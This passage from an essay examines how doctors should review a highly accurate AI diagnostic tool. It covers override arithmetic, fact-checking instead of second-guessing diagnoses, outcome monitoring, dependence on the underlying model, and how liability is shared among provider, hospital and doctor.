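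The figures compare AI alone with doctors alone, so they do not measure what happens when a doctor reviews the system's answer. That review would be difficult to do well. In 100 of the hard cases, the system gets 83 right and 17 wrong. Suppose the doctor spots eight of the wrong answers and finds the correct diagnosis for four of them. The total rises to 87 if the doctor leaves all the right answers alone. It stays at 83 if the doctor overturns four right answers, and falls to 77 if the doctor overturns ten.

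Few people could tell, by judgement alone, which of the system's answers to leave and which to change. A doctor who would get only 36 of those cases right unaided would be wrong in at least 47 of the cases that the system got right. To avoid doing harm overall, the doctor would have to give up their first opinion in at least 43 of those 47, yet stick to it in the few cases where the system is wrong.

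Case review should therefore change where a tool has proved more accurate than its reviewers on the deployer's own cases. A generalist should check whether the system had the right facts, rather than whether they would have made the same diagnosis. They can check whether the record belongs to this patient, whether the patient has mentioned something that nobody entered, and whether the patient wants the proposed treatment. The good overrides in Allegheny County were often of this kind. If the doctor still disagrees with the diagnosis, a specialist or a further test can settle it better than an override. Where staff remain more accurate than the tool, their full independent judgement is still worth having.

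System monitoring matters more in these conditions. A tool that is right 83 per cent of the time is still wrong for 17 patients in 100. If doctors rarely overrule it, the log of overrides will show few of those errors, so the hospital has to check what happened to the patients instead. The 83 per cent figure also applies to a particular combination of software. Sizov (2026) at the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that Microsoft tested MAI-DxO with models from several companies and got the best results with two of OpenAI's, and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. A hospital that switched to a cheaper model would have to measure the accuracy again.

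More accurate diagnosis also does not settle who is responsible when a diagnosis is wrong. The patient needs someone to explain the mistake, put it right and pay compensation, and software cannot take responsibility for any of these. It would be fair to hold the tool's provider responsible for defects that its tests should have found, the hospital for choosing the tool, testing it locally and staffing its oversight, and the doctor for the checks they had the time and information to make.

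Tambone and colleagues argue that meaningful oversight takes competence and independent judgement, not just a person's presence. They also propose the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which patients and courts can reasonably expect a professional to use a validated AI capability. Past that point, a doctor could be blamed for ignoring a good tool as well as for following a bad one. Hospitals would then owe their doctors clear written guidance on when to depart from the tool's advice. The recruiters and lenders in the European experiment had asked for the same kind of guidance.
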